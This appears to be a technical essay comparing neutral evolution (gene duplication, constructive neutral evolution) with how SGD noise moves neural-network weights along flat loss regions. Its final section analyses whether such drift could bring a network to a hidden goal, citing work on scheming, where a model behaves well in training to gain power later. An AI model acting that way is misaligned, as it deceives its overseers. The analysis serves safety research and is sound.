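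The chance of this outcome follows from two mutations. Suppose that each regulatory region fails at rate u_r and the coding region, which specifies the protein itself, at rate u_c. Suppose also that one working copy per tissue is enough and that useful mutations are too rare to matter. The first mutation to reach fixation can strike either copy, and both have the same rates. A hit to the coding region destroys the copy. The copy survives in part if the mutation strikes one of its two regulatory regions instead, which has the probability

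2u_r / (2u_r + u_c).

Say that copy 1 has lost its fin region. Copy 2 now has to keep both its fin region and its coding region, and selection removes any mutation that damages either. Three neutral mutations remain possible. Copy 1 can lose its brain region, at rate u_r, or its coding region, at rate u_c, and in both cases it becomes useless. Or copy 2 can lose its brain region, also at rate u_r, and then the organism needs both copies. The last of these comes first with probability

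u_r / (2u_r + u_c).

Multiplying the two steps gives the chance that both copies survive:

2u_r² / (2u_r + u_c)².

The general formula of Force and colleagues reduces to the same expression for two subfunctions. If all three regions fail at the same rate, the chance is 2/9, or about 22 per cent. It cannot exceed one half, because even if the coding region never failed, the second mutation would hit the damaged copy half the time.

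Genes with more regulatory regions have better odds, since there are more ways for the copies to divide the work before one of them fails completely. The general formula gives these chances that both copies survive:

| Rate for each regulatory region, relative to the coding region | Two subfunctions | Five subfunctions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.4% | 9% |
| 0.3 | 7% | 30% |
| 1 | 22% | 61% |

The model can therefore explain the high survival rates in fish and maize only if genes have many separately breakable functions or regulatory regions that fail often. Force and colleagues thought this was plausible because of the size of these regions in animals and plants. They offered a possible example in the zebrafish, which has two copies of the gene *engrailed-1*, one active in the developing fin and the other in certain nerve cells of the hindbrain and spinal cord. Mice and chickens have a single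 copy that is active in both the corresponding limb and nerve cells.

Stoltzfus pointed out that duplicate genes can also become necessary by losing some of their activity instead of whole functions. Suppose an organism needs one unit of a gene's activity and each copy supplies one. If mutations reduce one copy to 0.7 and the other to 0.6, the total of 1.3 is still sufficient, but losing either copy would now be harmful. In his simulations, this process preserved roughly 10 to 30 per cent of duplicate pairs.

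By either route, damage preserves a second gene that would otherwise have disappeared within a few million years. Mutations then have much longer to give that gene a new function, so a neutral loss of function can make a later innovation possible. Copying units in an artificial network creates a similar redundancy, but experiments are needed to show whether training divides the work between the copies.

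### Objections and replies

Dave Speijer, a critic of the theory, has questioned whether it adds anything to the familiar fact that neutral mutations drift. Catherall‐Ostler and Dixit answer that drift has no direction. It is just as likely to make a system simpler as more complex, and it produces a trend only when combined with presuppression and a biased supply of mutations. The two-state chain supports their answer. With equal rates in both directions, half the systems would be dependent, and the bias accounts for the other 45 percentage points.

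Population size is a more serious difficulty. Masking is rarely perfect, and an intron that relies on a borrowed protein may work slightly less well than one that does not. Such a defect is nearly neutral, and so escapes selection, only if it reduces fitness by much less than 1/N, where N is the effective population size. Palazzo and Kejiou (2022), in *Non-Darwinian Molecular Biology*, put N at about 10,000 for humans.

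According to the fixation formula of nearly neutral theory, if the dependent state reduces fitness by s, a mutation that creates the dependency is about e^(−2Ns) times as likely to reach fixation as one that removes it. The ratchet's bias of 20 to 1 then becomes 20e^(−2Ns) to 1. If s is one in 100,000, the dependent share is 94 per cent in a population of 10,000, one half in a population of 150,000 and almost zero in a population of a million. A strong mutation bias can thus outweigh a very small fitness disadvantage, but only up to a fairly sharp limit.

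Lukeš and colleagues accept that population size matters and argue that this supports the theory. Animals, plants and other organisms with a cell nucleus have smaller populations than bacteria, and they also have most of the apparently needless machinery. Muñoz-Gómez, Bilolikar and colleagues (2021), in *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later*, add that the molecular machines of bacteria are often streamlined. This fits the theory, but the same pattern would appear if the extra parts were useful in complex cells and not in simple ones. The duplication model is also limited to small populations. Force and colleagues assume that population size multiplied by the rate of disabling mutations stays below about 0.01. If that rate is one in a million, the population must be smaller than about 10,000.

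Extra parts also use energy and materials, so selection can act against them. In cases like that of CYT-18, the added burden is probably small, because the cell makes the protein anyway. A duplicate gene or a guide RNA is something more for the cell to make, and it can persist at first only if it reduces fitness by less than the limit set by population size. Once several dependencies exist, however, selection may not remove even a part that is a considerable burden. If ten sites need the same guide RNA, the cell saves nothing until all ten are repaired. Selection for economy can therefore stop the process early on but has little effect later. Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues list as open questions how much spare capacity burdens the cell and how much damage it can mask. They also describe the theory as largely verbal, without the general mathematics that would let biologists predict how much complexity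 to expect.

Lukeš and colleagues argue that a complicated system's present role is a poor guide to its origin, because a structure that arose neutrally can later acquire a use through selection. Some introns now help to regulate genes, for example, but they need not have arisen for that purpose. They make the same distinction for RNA editing, for which biologists have suggested benefits such as gene regulation and defence against viruses. Trypanosomes edit messages that they do not need at their current life stage, and some mutants keep the whole editing apparatus running after losing all their mitochondrial DNA. These facts count against a finely tuned regulatory role today, but they do not settle how editing began, because a system that was once useful can stop being useful.

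A system's current usefulness, or lack of it, does not prove whether its origin was adaptive or neutral. Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues think the best test is to reconstruct the system's ancestral or intermediate forms and see whether the simpler version worked just as well. Biologists have reconstructed such forms for several proteins.

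## Theory: how gradient noise moves a network whose loss has stopped falling

Mutation drives both a population's movement over a neutral network and the build-up of dependencies inside an organism. A neural network's weights keep moving after the loss has levelled off because each batch of examples gives a slightly different gradient. The model with two weights and the low-loss curve w₁·w₂ = 1 is simple enough that we can follow this movement exactly.

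### Along the curve w₁·w₂ = 1

For a single example with input x, let r be the target (x plus a random error) minus the output w₁·w₂·x. The loss on that example is r², and its slopes are −2rx·w₂ for w₁ and −2rx·w₁ for w₂. If η is the learning rate and k is short for 2rx, one step of SGD changes the two weights to

w₁ + ηk·w₂ and w₂ + ηk·w₁.

Call w₁² − w₂² the imbalance. When both new weights are squared and subtracted, the terms in ηk cancel, so the step multiplies the imbalance by exactly

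1 − η²k².

For small steps, this factor is below one whether the error is positive or negative, so almost every example brings the two weights slightly closer in size. Gradient descent with infinitely small steps would preserve the imbalance.

On the curve, only the random error remains, and k² averages 4. With a learning rate of 0.01, the imbalance shrinks by 0.04 per cent per step and halves about every 1,700 steps. A model that starts at (2, ½) reaches roughly w₁ = 1.02 after 10,000 steps. Halving the learning rate quadruples the number of steps needed. Averaging over batches of B examples multiplies the number of steps by B, because the errors partly cancel.

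Arditi and colleagues explain the destination by the size of the gradients. On the curve, the expected squared gradient for one example is

4(w₁² + 1/w₁²),

which is 17 at w₁ = 2 and falls to its minimum of 8 at w₁ = 1 and w₁ = −1. The loss is the same at all these points, but the random kicks are weakest where the weights are balanced, and SGD ends there.

### An extra term in the loss

Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, give a general rule of which the curve is one case. It starts from the difference between a finite step and smooth descent. Let g be the gradient and H the Hessian at the current weights θ. Smooth descent for a time η leads to approximately

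θ − ηg + (η²/2)Hg,

where the last term arises because the slope changes on the way. Gradient descent uses the initial slope for the whole step and ends at θ − ηg. To make smooth descent end there too, one can add (η/4)|g|² to the loss. The slope of this addition is (η/2)Hg, and over a time η it cancels the unwanted term.

For a single weight w with loss ½hw² and ηh = 0.2, a gradient step multiplies w by 0.8. Smooth descent multiplies it by 0.819 on the original loss and by 0.803 on the modified loss, so the modified loss matches the gradient step more closely.

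In SGD, every batch has its own loss and its own correction. Averaging over batches gives the effective loss

training loss + (η/4) × expected squared batch gradient.

The expected squared batch gradient is the square of the full gradient plus V/B, where V is the variance of the gradient between single examples. On a low-loss set the full gradient is zero, so the extra term, which is η/4 times the expected squared batch gradient, becomes ηV/(4B). Full-batch descent has no such noise, so it stops. SGD also stops if the network fits every example perfectly, because every batch gradient is then zero. For the curve w₁·w₂ = 1, the extra term is (η/B)(w₁² + w₂²), and its slope gives the same shrinking imbalance as the calculation above.

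Ziyin and colleagues proved that the extra term removes almost every continuous symmetry of the loss. For example, rescaling a unit's incoming and outgoing weights leaves its output the same but changes the size of its gradients, and therefore the effective loss. The only symmetries that can survive are those that preserve the overall size of the weights, such as rotations, and discrete ones, such as swapping two units. The researchers also saw a sign of the extra term in ResNet-18, an image classifier. When they cut the learning rate after 100 passes through the data, the gradients grew. The training loss alone doesn't explain this growth, but a smaller learning rate weakens the extra term's penalty on large gradients.

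### Diffusion and bias

Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, describe the movement without assuming a particular kind of noise. They picture the low-loss set as the floor of a valley and divide the gradient noise into a part along the floor and a part across the valley.

Noise along the flat directions produces undirected diffusion, the counterpart of genetic drift. Each step is about η long, where η is the learning rate, and random steps partly cancel, so the distance after n steps is about η√n. The weights therefore need about 1/η² steps to move a distance of order one.

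Noise across the floor pushes the weights up the valley's sides, and the slope brings them back. Suppose that the loss at a height u up the side is ½hu², where the curvature h varies along the valley, and that the noise across it has variance s². The average of u² then settles at ηs²/(2h). Since the weights are usually a little way up the side, they also feel a slight slope along the valley, towards the stretches where the sides are less steep. If h′ is the rate at which the curvature changes along the valley, the resulting movement per step is

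η²s²h′ / (4h),

in the direction of lower curvature. This is the noise-induced bias. It is tiny, but nothing pushes back, and it too adds up to a distance of order one after about 1/η² steps. With a learning rate of 0.01 that means about 10,000 steps, and with 0.001 about a million, apart from constants that depend on the noise and the valley. Reaching the floor in the first place takes only about 1/η steps. Crossing a ridge into another valley takes a time that grows exponentially with 1/η, so at small learning rates the floor is the only practical way to go far.

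How much of the movement is undirected depends on the noise. With label noise, where random errors in the targets cause the gradient noise, Li and colleagues found only bias along the floor and no diffusion. The reason applies beyond label noise. A batch can change the weights only in directions that alter the network's output on its examples, so no batch gradient has a component along a direction that leaves the output unchanged on every training example. To leading order, then, a network on a floor made up of such directions moves along it only through noise-induced bias. This differs greatly from a small population on a neutral network, which moves only by drift.

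The weights do diffuse along the floor if the noise is equally strong in all directions, or if the loss is flat only because it falls on some examples as much as it rises on others. When such noise is stronger in some places than in others, the weights spend more time where it is weak. Suppose they leave a noisy stretch with probability 0.2 per step and the neighbouring quiet stretch with probability 0.1, and each stretch leads only to the other. They then spend two thirds of their time in the quiet stretch, although no single step is biased towards it. A lone walker on a neutral network does not spend more time in some places than in others, because a mutation is as likely as its reverse. An SGD step depends on the noise where it starts, so a move from a noisy place to a quiet one is more likely than the return.

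The effective loss also misses some of the movement that the framework predicts. If the noise were the same everywhere, the expected squared gradient would be constant along the floor and the extra term would predict no bias, but the formula above still predicts that the weights move towards wider stretches. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows in general when the effective loss predicts where SGD will end. Their predictions were inaccurate when the inputs and the errors varied most in different directions.

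### A change of behaviour at constant loss

Bias along a symmetry direction cannot change what a network does, but the same mechanism also acts along flat directions that come from gaps in the data. The earlier model scores pictures for "dog" with a weight *a* on a dog's shape and a weight *b* on snow, and in its training pictures every dog stands in snow and nothing else does. Suppose the snow signal has strength 2, because snow fills so much of each picture, while the dog's shape has strength 1. All settings with *a* + 2*b* = 1 then fit the pictures equally well. Suppose also that *a* and *b* are each the product of two weights, and that the labellers' scores scatter around 1.

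If each pair of weights is balanced, and *a* and *b* are non-negative, the expected squared gradient is proportional to *a* + 4*b*. Along the line this equals 1 + 2*b*, which is smallest at *b* = 0. A model that first fits the data at *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.4 gives a fox in snow a score of 0.8. Continued SGD moves the model towards *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, where the fox scores 0, without changing the expected training loss.

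The improvement depends on the relative strengths of the two signals. The noise-induced bias favours the weaker signal, regardless of what the person who trained the model wanted, because errors cause smaller gradients in the weights attached to that signal. If the dog's shape had strength 2 and snow had strength 1, SGD would move the model to rely on snow alone, and the fox would score 1.

Li and colleagues proved a related result for larger models, in which only κ of d inputs matter and the weight on each input is a difference of two squares. SGD with label noise can find the right inputs from a number of examples proportional to κ·ln d, while full gradient descent from large starting weights needs a number proportional to d. The bias towards few active inputs helps here because the true function depends on only a few inputs.

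### Does SGD find flat minima?

Many researchers hold that SGD moves towards flat minima, and that this is why trained networks do well on new data. The curve w₁·w₂ = 1 seems to support the first claim. The curvature of the loss is 8.5 at (2, ½) and 4 at (1, 1), exactly half the expected squared gradient at each point, so any movement towards weaker noise is also movement towards flatter regions.

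*Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) shows that the agreement between sharpness and the expected squared gradient depends on the errors. The paper defines sharpness as the sum of the loss's curvatures in all weight directions. Near a good fit, with squared error, sharpness adds up how strongly each output responds to changes in the weights, counting every output equally. The expected squared gradient adds up the same responses, but counts each in proportion to the variance of that output's errors. If all outputs have equally large, independent errors, the two measures are proportional. Otherwise SGD can reduce the response of a noisy output while increasing that of a less noisy one, and the total sharpness may rise.

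They solved this exactly for networks that only multiply by matrices. For two layers that have to reproduce two independent inputs of equal variance, the flattest solution has a sharpness of 8. If the errors in one output have 100 times the variance of those in the other, their formula gives a sharpness of 18.7 for the solution with the smallest gradient fluctuations, more than twice the minimum. With very many layers, the ratio is about three. The ratio grows without limit as the errors become more uneven.

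In experiments, Xu and colleagues found that more uneven label noise led to sharper solutions in simple layered networks, recurrent networks and transformers, the architecture of language models. When they switched a network of matrices from SGD to full-batch descent midway through training, the sharpening stopped, which is good evidence that gradient noise caused it. They suggest that language models may sharpen for the same reason, since some words are much easier to predict than others, but they did not isolate that cause in a large model. Their theory also covers only fairly small learning rates, and full-batch descent can increase sharpness for other reasons while the loss is still falling.

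The optimiser also affects which solutions are favoured. Most large networks train with Adam, a variant of SGD that averages recent gradients and divides each weight's step by the typical size of its gradient. Li, Wen and Lyu (2025) proved in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* that under label noise SGD reduces the sum of the curvatures for the individual weights, while Adam reduces the sum of their square roots. For example, if two weights have curvatures of 2 and 2 in one solution and 5 and 0 in another, the sums are 4 and 5, so SGD favours the first. The sums of square roots are 2.83 and 2.24, so Adam favours the second, which is sharper by the usual measure but concentrates the curvature in one weight. This bias helped Adam find the few relevant inputs from less data in a simple regression problem, but it gave no advantage in factorising matrices. Momentum, the averaging of past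 gradients, had no effect on the bias.

The claim that SGD favours flat minima is therefore too general. SGD tends towards regions where the gradient fluctuates little, and these can be flat or sharp depending on the errors in the data.

### Collapse towards simpler networks

Gradient noise can also eliminate working parts of a network. In *Stochastic Collapse*, Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) studied sets of weights that SGD can never leave once it enters them. If all the weights into and out of a unit are zero, then for most common types of unit every gradient on those weights is zero, so the unit stays dead. If two units in a layer have identical incoming and outgoing weights, they receive identical updates and stay identical. In both cases, a smaller network could compute the same function.

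Noise can move the weights towards such a set even when the loss slopes away from it. Close to the set, both the slope and the noise shrink in proportion to the distance, so each step roughly multiplies that distance by a random factor. Suppose the factor is 1.5 or 0.6 with equal chance. Its average is 1.05, so the expected distance grows by 5 per cent per step. But a step of 1.5 and a step of 0.6 together multiply the distance by 0.9, so over many steps the distance shrinks towards zero in nearly every run. Chen and colleagues showed that SGD can settle this way at a saddle point or even a local maximum of the training loss, if the noise is strong enough relative to the loss's downward curvature. A higher learning rate makes this more likely.

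They looked for the effect in two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. They counted a unit as vanished if its incoming and outgoing weights were below 10 per cent of the largest in its layer, and two units as identical if their weights differed by no more than about 10 per cent of their size. Higher learning rates generally left fewer independent units, but the effect of batch size was less regular than the theory suggests. Training loss and test accuracy had levelled off by 10,000 steps, but the number of independent units kept falling when training continued at a high learning rate. The longer the networks trained at this high rate, the better they did on new images after the rate was cut.

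The way a network stores its weights can determine whether part of it disappears. Arditi and colleagues trained layers that add a correction W·h to their input h, on a task where the best output was the input itself. When W was a single weight matrix, it stayed far from zero. When W was the product of two matrices, SGD shrank it to zero, even though the network could still compute exactly the same functions. The gradient for each of the two matrices contains the other as a factor, so the noise disappears only when both are zero.

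### What weight decay adds

Weight decay, a common addition to training, shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which amounts to adding γ times the sum of squared weights to the loss. On the curve w₁·w₂ = 1, gradient noise acts like a term of the same form, with γ replaced by η/B, the learning rate divided by the batch size. With a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 64, it acts like a weight decay of about 0.00016. An actual weight decay of 0.01 would balance the two weights about 60 times faster, even without noise.

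In other models the two effects compete. Ziyin and colleagues showed that in a ReLU network gradient noise alone would equalise the squared gradients of the layers, while weight decay alone would equalise their squared weights, and that the two together lead to a compromise. Weight decay can also choose between solutions that noise favours equally. Arditi and colleagues found that, in their layers with single-matrix corrections, even noise led SGD to many different pairs of rotations that cancel each other, and that weight decay on the corrections brought both rotations close to the identity.

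Weight decay can even sustain diffusion. Arditi and colleagues cite a model by Pashakhanloo and Koulakov that is trained to reproduce its input, with no errors in the targets. Its hidden units keep drifting among rotated versions of the same solution, but only while weight decay is on. Without weight decay, the model can fit every example exactly, so the gradient noise vanishes.

### Genetic drift and SGD noise compared

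| | Population on a neutral network | SGD on a low-loss set |
|---|---|---|
| Source of randomness | Which mutations arise and which individuals leave offspring | Which examples, with which errors, are in each batch |
| What moves | Many individuals, or in effect a single walker if mutants are rare | One weight setting |
| Size of a step | One position in the sequence | All weights at once, in proportion to the learning rate and the local gradient |
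| Effectively neutral | Fitness differences well below 1/N | Loss differences well below the accompanying change in the extra term |
| Bias | None for a single walker if mutation is symmetric, and a weak pull towards robustness in large populations | Usually towards small gradient fluctuations |
| Time to travel far | Proportional to 1/μ | Proportional to 1/η² |

The entries for neutrality correspond closely. In a small population, drift can fix slightly harmful mutations. On the curve w₁·w₂ = 1, with a learning rate of 0.01 and one example per batch, moving from w₁ = 2 to w₁ = 1 lowers the extra term by 0.0225. SGD would still move this way if the loss along the curve rose gently by much less than that. With batches of 100, the rise would have to be much less than 0.000225. The ratio of learning rate to batch size, η/B, therefore has much the same role as 1/N, where N is the population size,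 since both determine how large a disadvantage random change can overcome.

Training resembles neutral evolution more closely if the weights mutate. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analysed a procedure that adds a small random number to every weight of a single network. It always keeps the change if the loss falls, and keeps it with a probability below one if the loss rises. For very small mutations, the procedure is equivalent to gradient descent plus noise of equal strength in all directions, and it needs no population. The network diffuses along the floor of a valley and spends more time in the wide stretches, because more mutations are tolerable there. A stretch with four times the curvature is half as wide, and the weights spend half as long in it. Ordinary batch noise, by contrast, has little or no component along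 the floor.

Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, compare SGD with a procedure that tries many random changes and keeps the best. The two agree on average when there are very many trials and the steps are very small, and using fewer trials adds noise. They propose that a flat minimum corresponds to a genotype that tolerates mutation, and that the tolerance comes from redundant ways of recognising the same pattern. On handwritten digits, their networks with flatter minima tolerated corrupted images better but did not learn new digits faster. However, the flat minima came partly from disabling random units during training, which directly encourages redundancy, so the experiment does not show that flatness itself caused the tolerance.

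The pull towards small fluctuations resembles selection for robustness but has a different cause. Selection for robustness needs competition within a large population, whereas the bias of SGD acts on a single trajectory. The outcomes can also differ, because selection favours tolerance of mutation itself, while uneven errors can lead SGD to settings that tolerate small weight changes less well.

Stochastic collapse differs more from constructive neutral evolution, in which needless parts accumulate because mutations that create dependencies outnumber those that remove them. In stochastic collapse, the noise fades as a superfluous unit approaches zero or merges with a neighbour, so superfluous parts tend to disappear, much as in reductive neutral evolution. This mainly affects units that contribute little, because a strong slope in the loss keeps the rest from collapsing. A network could therefore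 still accumulate dependencies if its parts came to rely on one another before the noise removed them.

The difference is clearest in duplication. Two copies of a gene mutate independently, so they can come to divide its functions between them. Two exact copies of a network unit, with the same incoming and outgoing weights, receive the same update from every batch, so they cannot divide the work unless something else makes them differ. If the noise is strong enough to cause collapse, even copies that differ slightly will become identical again.

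## Theory: when a flat stretch leads to something new

Copying a unit of a trained network adds a flat direction to its loss. This is the clearest mathematical case in which movement along a flat stretch can lead to a lower loss, because the network can move from the stable part of the new direction to the rest, where the loss can decrease.

### One unit becomes a line

Take a unit that multiplies its input x by a weight w, applies a smooth curve σ, and multiplies the result by an output weight a. Now replace it with two copies that share the input weight w but have output weights γa and (1 − γ)a. Together they contribute

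γa·σ(wx) + (1 − γ)a·σ(wx) = a·σ(wx)

for every value of γ, so changing γ moves the larger network along a symmetry direction.

Fukumizu and Amari (1999), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, started with a small network at a critical point, where every slope of the loss is zero. A larger network can be made by replacing one hidden unit with two copies that have the same input weights and split the original output weight in the proportions γ and 1 − γ. Varying γ traces out a line of such networks, and they proved that every point on this line is a critical point of the larger network. The slope for each copy's output weight equals the slope for the original output weight, and the slope for each copy's input weight is the original slope times γ or 1 − γ. The original slopes are all zero, so the new ones are too.

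To see whether the weights can leave the line, suppose that the two input weights move apart by a distance d, while their average, weighted by γ and 1 − γ, stays at w. The first-order effects cancel, and the loss changes by about

½γ(1 − γ)·A·d².

Here A depends on the network's remaining errors and the curvature of σ, and is constant along the line. If A is positive, separating the copies raises the loss when γ is between 0 and 1 and lowers it when γ is outside that range. If A is negative, the reverse is true. In both cases, the stable part of the line, where separating the copies raises the loss, ends where one copy has an output weight of zero.

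In Fukumizu and Amari's first example, with one input and two hidden units, A was 1.91. Separating the input weights by 0.1 therefore raises the loss by about 0.0024 at γ = ½ but lowers it by about 0.0072 at γ = 1.5. They also tested a million random points close to γ = ½, and all had a higher loss.

The loss along the line is higher than the larger network's minimum, so the line is not a low-loss set, but training can leave it at the ends of its stable part. All points on the line compute the same function, much as the genotypes on a neutral network share a trait, but a small change in the weights can have different effects at different points.

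### How the weights leave the line

Wei, Amari and colleagues analysed the movement near such lines in 2008, and *Dynamics of Learning in MLP* (Amari, Ozeki and colleagues, 2018) extended their analysis. When A is positive and γ is between 0 and 1, descent brings the two input weights together while moving γ away from ½. Sometimes γ passes 0 or 1 before the input weights meet, and the network then escapes without noise. According to their equation for these paths, which assumes small separations, a network at γ = 0.9 escapes this way if its input weights differ by more than about 0.21a. At γ = 0.75 they must differ by more than about 0.61a, and at γ = ½ no separation is enough.

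Otherwise descent stops on the stable part. SGD keeps fluctuating there, and according to Amari and colleagues, γ changes at random until it passes an exit, after which the loss falls. They add that this random change is very slow while the two input weights are close together. On the line itself, where the input weights are equal, both output weights receive the same update from every batch, so the difference between them can change only while noise keeps the input weights slightly apart.

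Fukumizu and Amari simulated such an escape in a network with two inputs and three hidden units, trained on 100 examples, one at a time. They started training close to the stable part, and the loss hardly fell for about 50,000 passes through the data, then dropped suddenly. They did not run full-batch descent from the same start, so the simulation doesn't show how much of the escape was due to random wandering and how much to slow descent.

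SGD's movement along the line is not purely random, because gradient noise biases it. Part of the expected squared gradient on the line is proportional to γ² + (1 − γ)², which is ½ at γ = ½ and 1 at the two exits, γ = 0 and γ = 1. SGD tends towards small gradient fluctuations, so it moves towards γ = ½. This takes it away from both exits if the stable part of the line lies between them, but towards the nearer exit if the stable parts lie outside that range. Maleknia and Sato (2026), in *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons*, mention earlier work on a two-unit network in which noise from single-example training prolonged plateaus by making the units more alike, which fits the first case. The example of the line therefore proves that a flat stretch can lead to an exit, but not that SGD will usually find the exit by wandering.

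### How often training gets stuck there

Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, measured how often training ends on such a stable stretch. They trained networks of one to five hidden units from many random starting points to fit a function of two inputs. Between 10 and 30 per cent of the runs without biases (constants added to each unit's input) ended on a stable stretch with duplicated units, but almost none of the runs with biases did. Training followed the full gradient without noise, so the networks could not wander along the stretch, and the results show how often a network would need to wander to make further progress.

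Biases matter because A is a single number only when each unit has one incoming weight. With several, A becomes a matrix of curvatures, and a stretch is stable only if the curvatures in all directions have the same sign. Each additional incoming weight, including a bias, adds a direction in which the sign can differ. If the signs differ, every point on the line has a direction in which the loss decreases.

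Amari and colleagues showed that a second output usually removes the stable part as well. *Semi-flat minima and saddle points by embedding neural networks to overparameterization* (Fukumizu, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2019) gives exact conditions for this. Suppose one output would improve if the unit's input weight rose, and the other would improve equally if it fell. For a single unit, the two effects cancel. Now let one copy of the unit contribute slightly more to the first output and the other copy slightly more to the second. The effects no longer cancel within each copy, so descent raises one input weight and lowers the other, and both errors shrink. The copies divide the unit's function between them, much as duplicate genes do in subfunctionalization, except that here every step lowers the loss. Training can still slow near the line, because the slopes there are small. In a simulation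 by Amari and colleagues, a second output shortened the plateau only a little.

Large networks can still have stable stretches. Petzka and Sminchisescu (2018), in *Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks*, constructed some in deep networks with one output, including networks with a layer that has at least as many units as there are training examples. They found that copying a unit in a deeper layer mostly produces points from which the loss can decrease. They also proved that, in networks this wide with no later bottleneck, every local minimum that is not global has a path out along which the loss never rises. They argue that SGD has a good chance of finding the way out, but only given enough time.

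### Channels that descend almost imperceptibly

Martinelli and colleagues found another kind of nearly flat stretch, which they call a channel to infinity. In a channel, the input weights of two units become more and more alike, while their output weights diverge, one towards plus infinity and the other towards minus infinity. Channels run parallel to the lines of duplicated units but not close to them.

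Suppose that the two input weights are w + ε and w − ε, and the output weights are 1/(2ε) and −1/(2ε). With ε = 0.01, the output weights are 50 and −50. The combined output is then approximately

x·σ′(wx),

where σ′ is the slope of σ. For a common choice of σ, this slope lies between 0 and 1 and acts as a gate that lets the input x through to a varying degree. One ordinary unit cannot compute this product, so the pair has gained a new ability. At the end of the channel, where ε reaches zero, the approximation would be exact.

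The loss keeps falling along a channel, but its slope is proportional to ε³, so doubling the output weights, which halves ε, makes the slope eight times smaller. Gradient descent with finite steps gets stuck well before the end of the channel because the sides become steeper as the floor becomes flatter. Once the curvature across the channel exceeds 2/η, where η is the learning rate, each step overshoots the floor and lands farther from it than it started. This curvature grows in proportion to 1/ε², so a learning rate four times smaller lets the output weights grow only about twice as large. Weight decay also stops movement along the channel early.

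Channels are much easier to reach than stable stretches. Martinelli and colleagues trained 4,420 networks with biases, starting from random weights. On every data set, a substantial share of the networks ended up in channels, and the share was larger when the target function was rougher. Their final losses were similar to those at ordinary minima. A network in a channel can therefore look as if it has stopped at a flat minimum while descent is still changing its function. Anyone looking for drift in a trained network has to rule out this slow descent first.

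The researchers also started one network on a line of duplicated units, at γ = 1.5, and moved it off the line by only 0.00001. It descended into a channel when moved in one direction and reached an ordinary minimum when moved in the other, ending up with a different function in each case.

### What an undirected search can find

The line of duplicated units has only one flat direction, so a random walker on its stable part must eventually reach an end. In more dimensions, a walker can easily miss its target.

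Suppose that a point moves at random, equally in all directions, through a region of size R with k flat dimensions, and that the target has size r. Divide the region into cells of size r, of which there are about (R/r)^k. To cross the region by random steps of length r, the point needs about (R/r)² steps, and it visits at most that many cells on the way. Its chance of hitting the target during one crossing is therefore about (R/r)² divided by (R/r)^k. For k above two, the expected number of crossings is roughly

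(R/r)^(k−2).

If the region is ten times as wide as the target, this gives 10 crossings in three dimensions, 1,000 in five and 100 million in ten. In two dimensions the wait grows only with the logarithm of R/r.

Mathematicians study the exact version as the narrow escape problem, which asks how long a randomly moving particle takes to leave a closed region through a small hole. *The narrow escape problem in arbitrary dimension* (2026) approximates the average time as the holes shrink. For two and three dimensions, *Competition between slow and fast regimes for extreme first passage times of diffusion* (2020) describes how the time to reach a small target becomes exponentially distributed. The particle's chance of reaching the target in the next stretch of time is then the same however long it has already been moving.

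With a learning rate of 0.01 and noise of about unit strength along the floor, crossing a region of size one takes about 10,000 steps. The search in ten dimensions would then take about a trillion steps, so a run of a million steps would have roughly a one-in-a-million chance of success. Ordinary batch noise often has little or no component along the floor, which would make the chance even smaller. As with a population searching a neutral network, the search time depends mostly on the size of the region of equivalent solutions.

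However, a target need not be small in every direction. If only three of the ten flat directions matter for reaching it, and the weights can take any values in the other seven, the exponent is 3 − 2 instead of 10 − 2, and the search takes about 10 crossings. If only one direction matters, the target spans the whole region like a wall, and the walker soon hits it. An undirected search can therefore find exits that depend on one or two combinations of weights, even in a very large network, but it has almost no chance of finding one that requires ten combinations to be right at once.

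The estimate changes if noise-induced bias steadily pushes the network towards the target. The network then arrives after about 10,000 steps, however many flat dimensions there are.

### From exits to goals

These results allow a more exact statement of the argument that movement along flat directions could bring a network to a goal that descent alone would not reach. The argument needs four premises:

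1. The goal would make the network behave differently only on inputs outside the training data.
2. A path of equal or nearly equal loss leads from the present weights towards weights with that goal.
3. The target is wide enough for an undirected search, or something pushes the weights along the path.
4. The goal persists once the network has reached it.

The best support for the first premise is that training data leave many combinations of features untested, such as the fox in snow that the dog pictures left out. A goal that affects behaviour only in rare situations can vary even more without changing the training loss. However, Maleknia and Sato proved for small networks that one function usually minimises the training loss when there are at least as many examples as weights and little error in the targets. The weights can then vary only by swapping units and changing signs, neither of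 which affects behaviour. Their proof assumes inputs varied enough to determine every weight, and the dog pictures are not that varied. The premise therefore depends more on how many kinds of situation the data cover than on the number of examples. It is also less plausible for a broad goal, which would probably change some of the outputs that training checks.

A flat path to a new goal may not exist. Joe Carlsmith discussed a related problem in his 2023 report on scheming, in which a model behaves well in training in order to gain power later. SGD changes a model in small steps, so it might not be able to reach such a goal if the intermediate stages brought no improvement. A flat path would remove this obstacle, since the intermediate stages would only have to avoid raising the loss. Martinelli and colleagues cite experiments in which low-loss paths connect the results of different training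 runs. Petzka and Sminchisescu proved that very wide networks have paths from poor minima to lower training loss, but their theorem doesn't guarantee a path to any particular goal. Low-loss sets can also consist of separate pieces, as the curve w₁·w₂ = 1 does. If a goal needs new machinery inside the network, a flat path to it would require every partly built stage of that machinery to leave the training outputs intact.

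The hitting-time estimate makes the third premise the hardest to satisfy for a specific, complicated goal. Such a goal probably requires many combinations of weights to be right at once, in which case an undirected search will not find it in any practical training run. The premise is much more plausible if the network already has most of what the goal requires, such as a representation of it and the ability to plan, so that only one or two combinations have to change. Many different weight settings might also produce the same goal, which would make the target larger. Noise-induced bias could push the network towards a goal, but only if the weights that produce the goal also happened to make the gradients less noisy.

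Goals differ most from the line of duplicated units in their persistence. The loss falls beyond the exits of that line, so descent carries the network further away and it does not return. If a new goal leaves the training loss unchanged, nothing comparable keeps the network there. In the example with ten flat dimensions, a point that wandered evenly would spend only about one ten-billionth of its time inside the target, so it would almost always leave soon after arriving.

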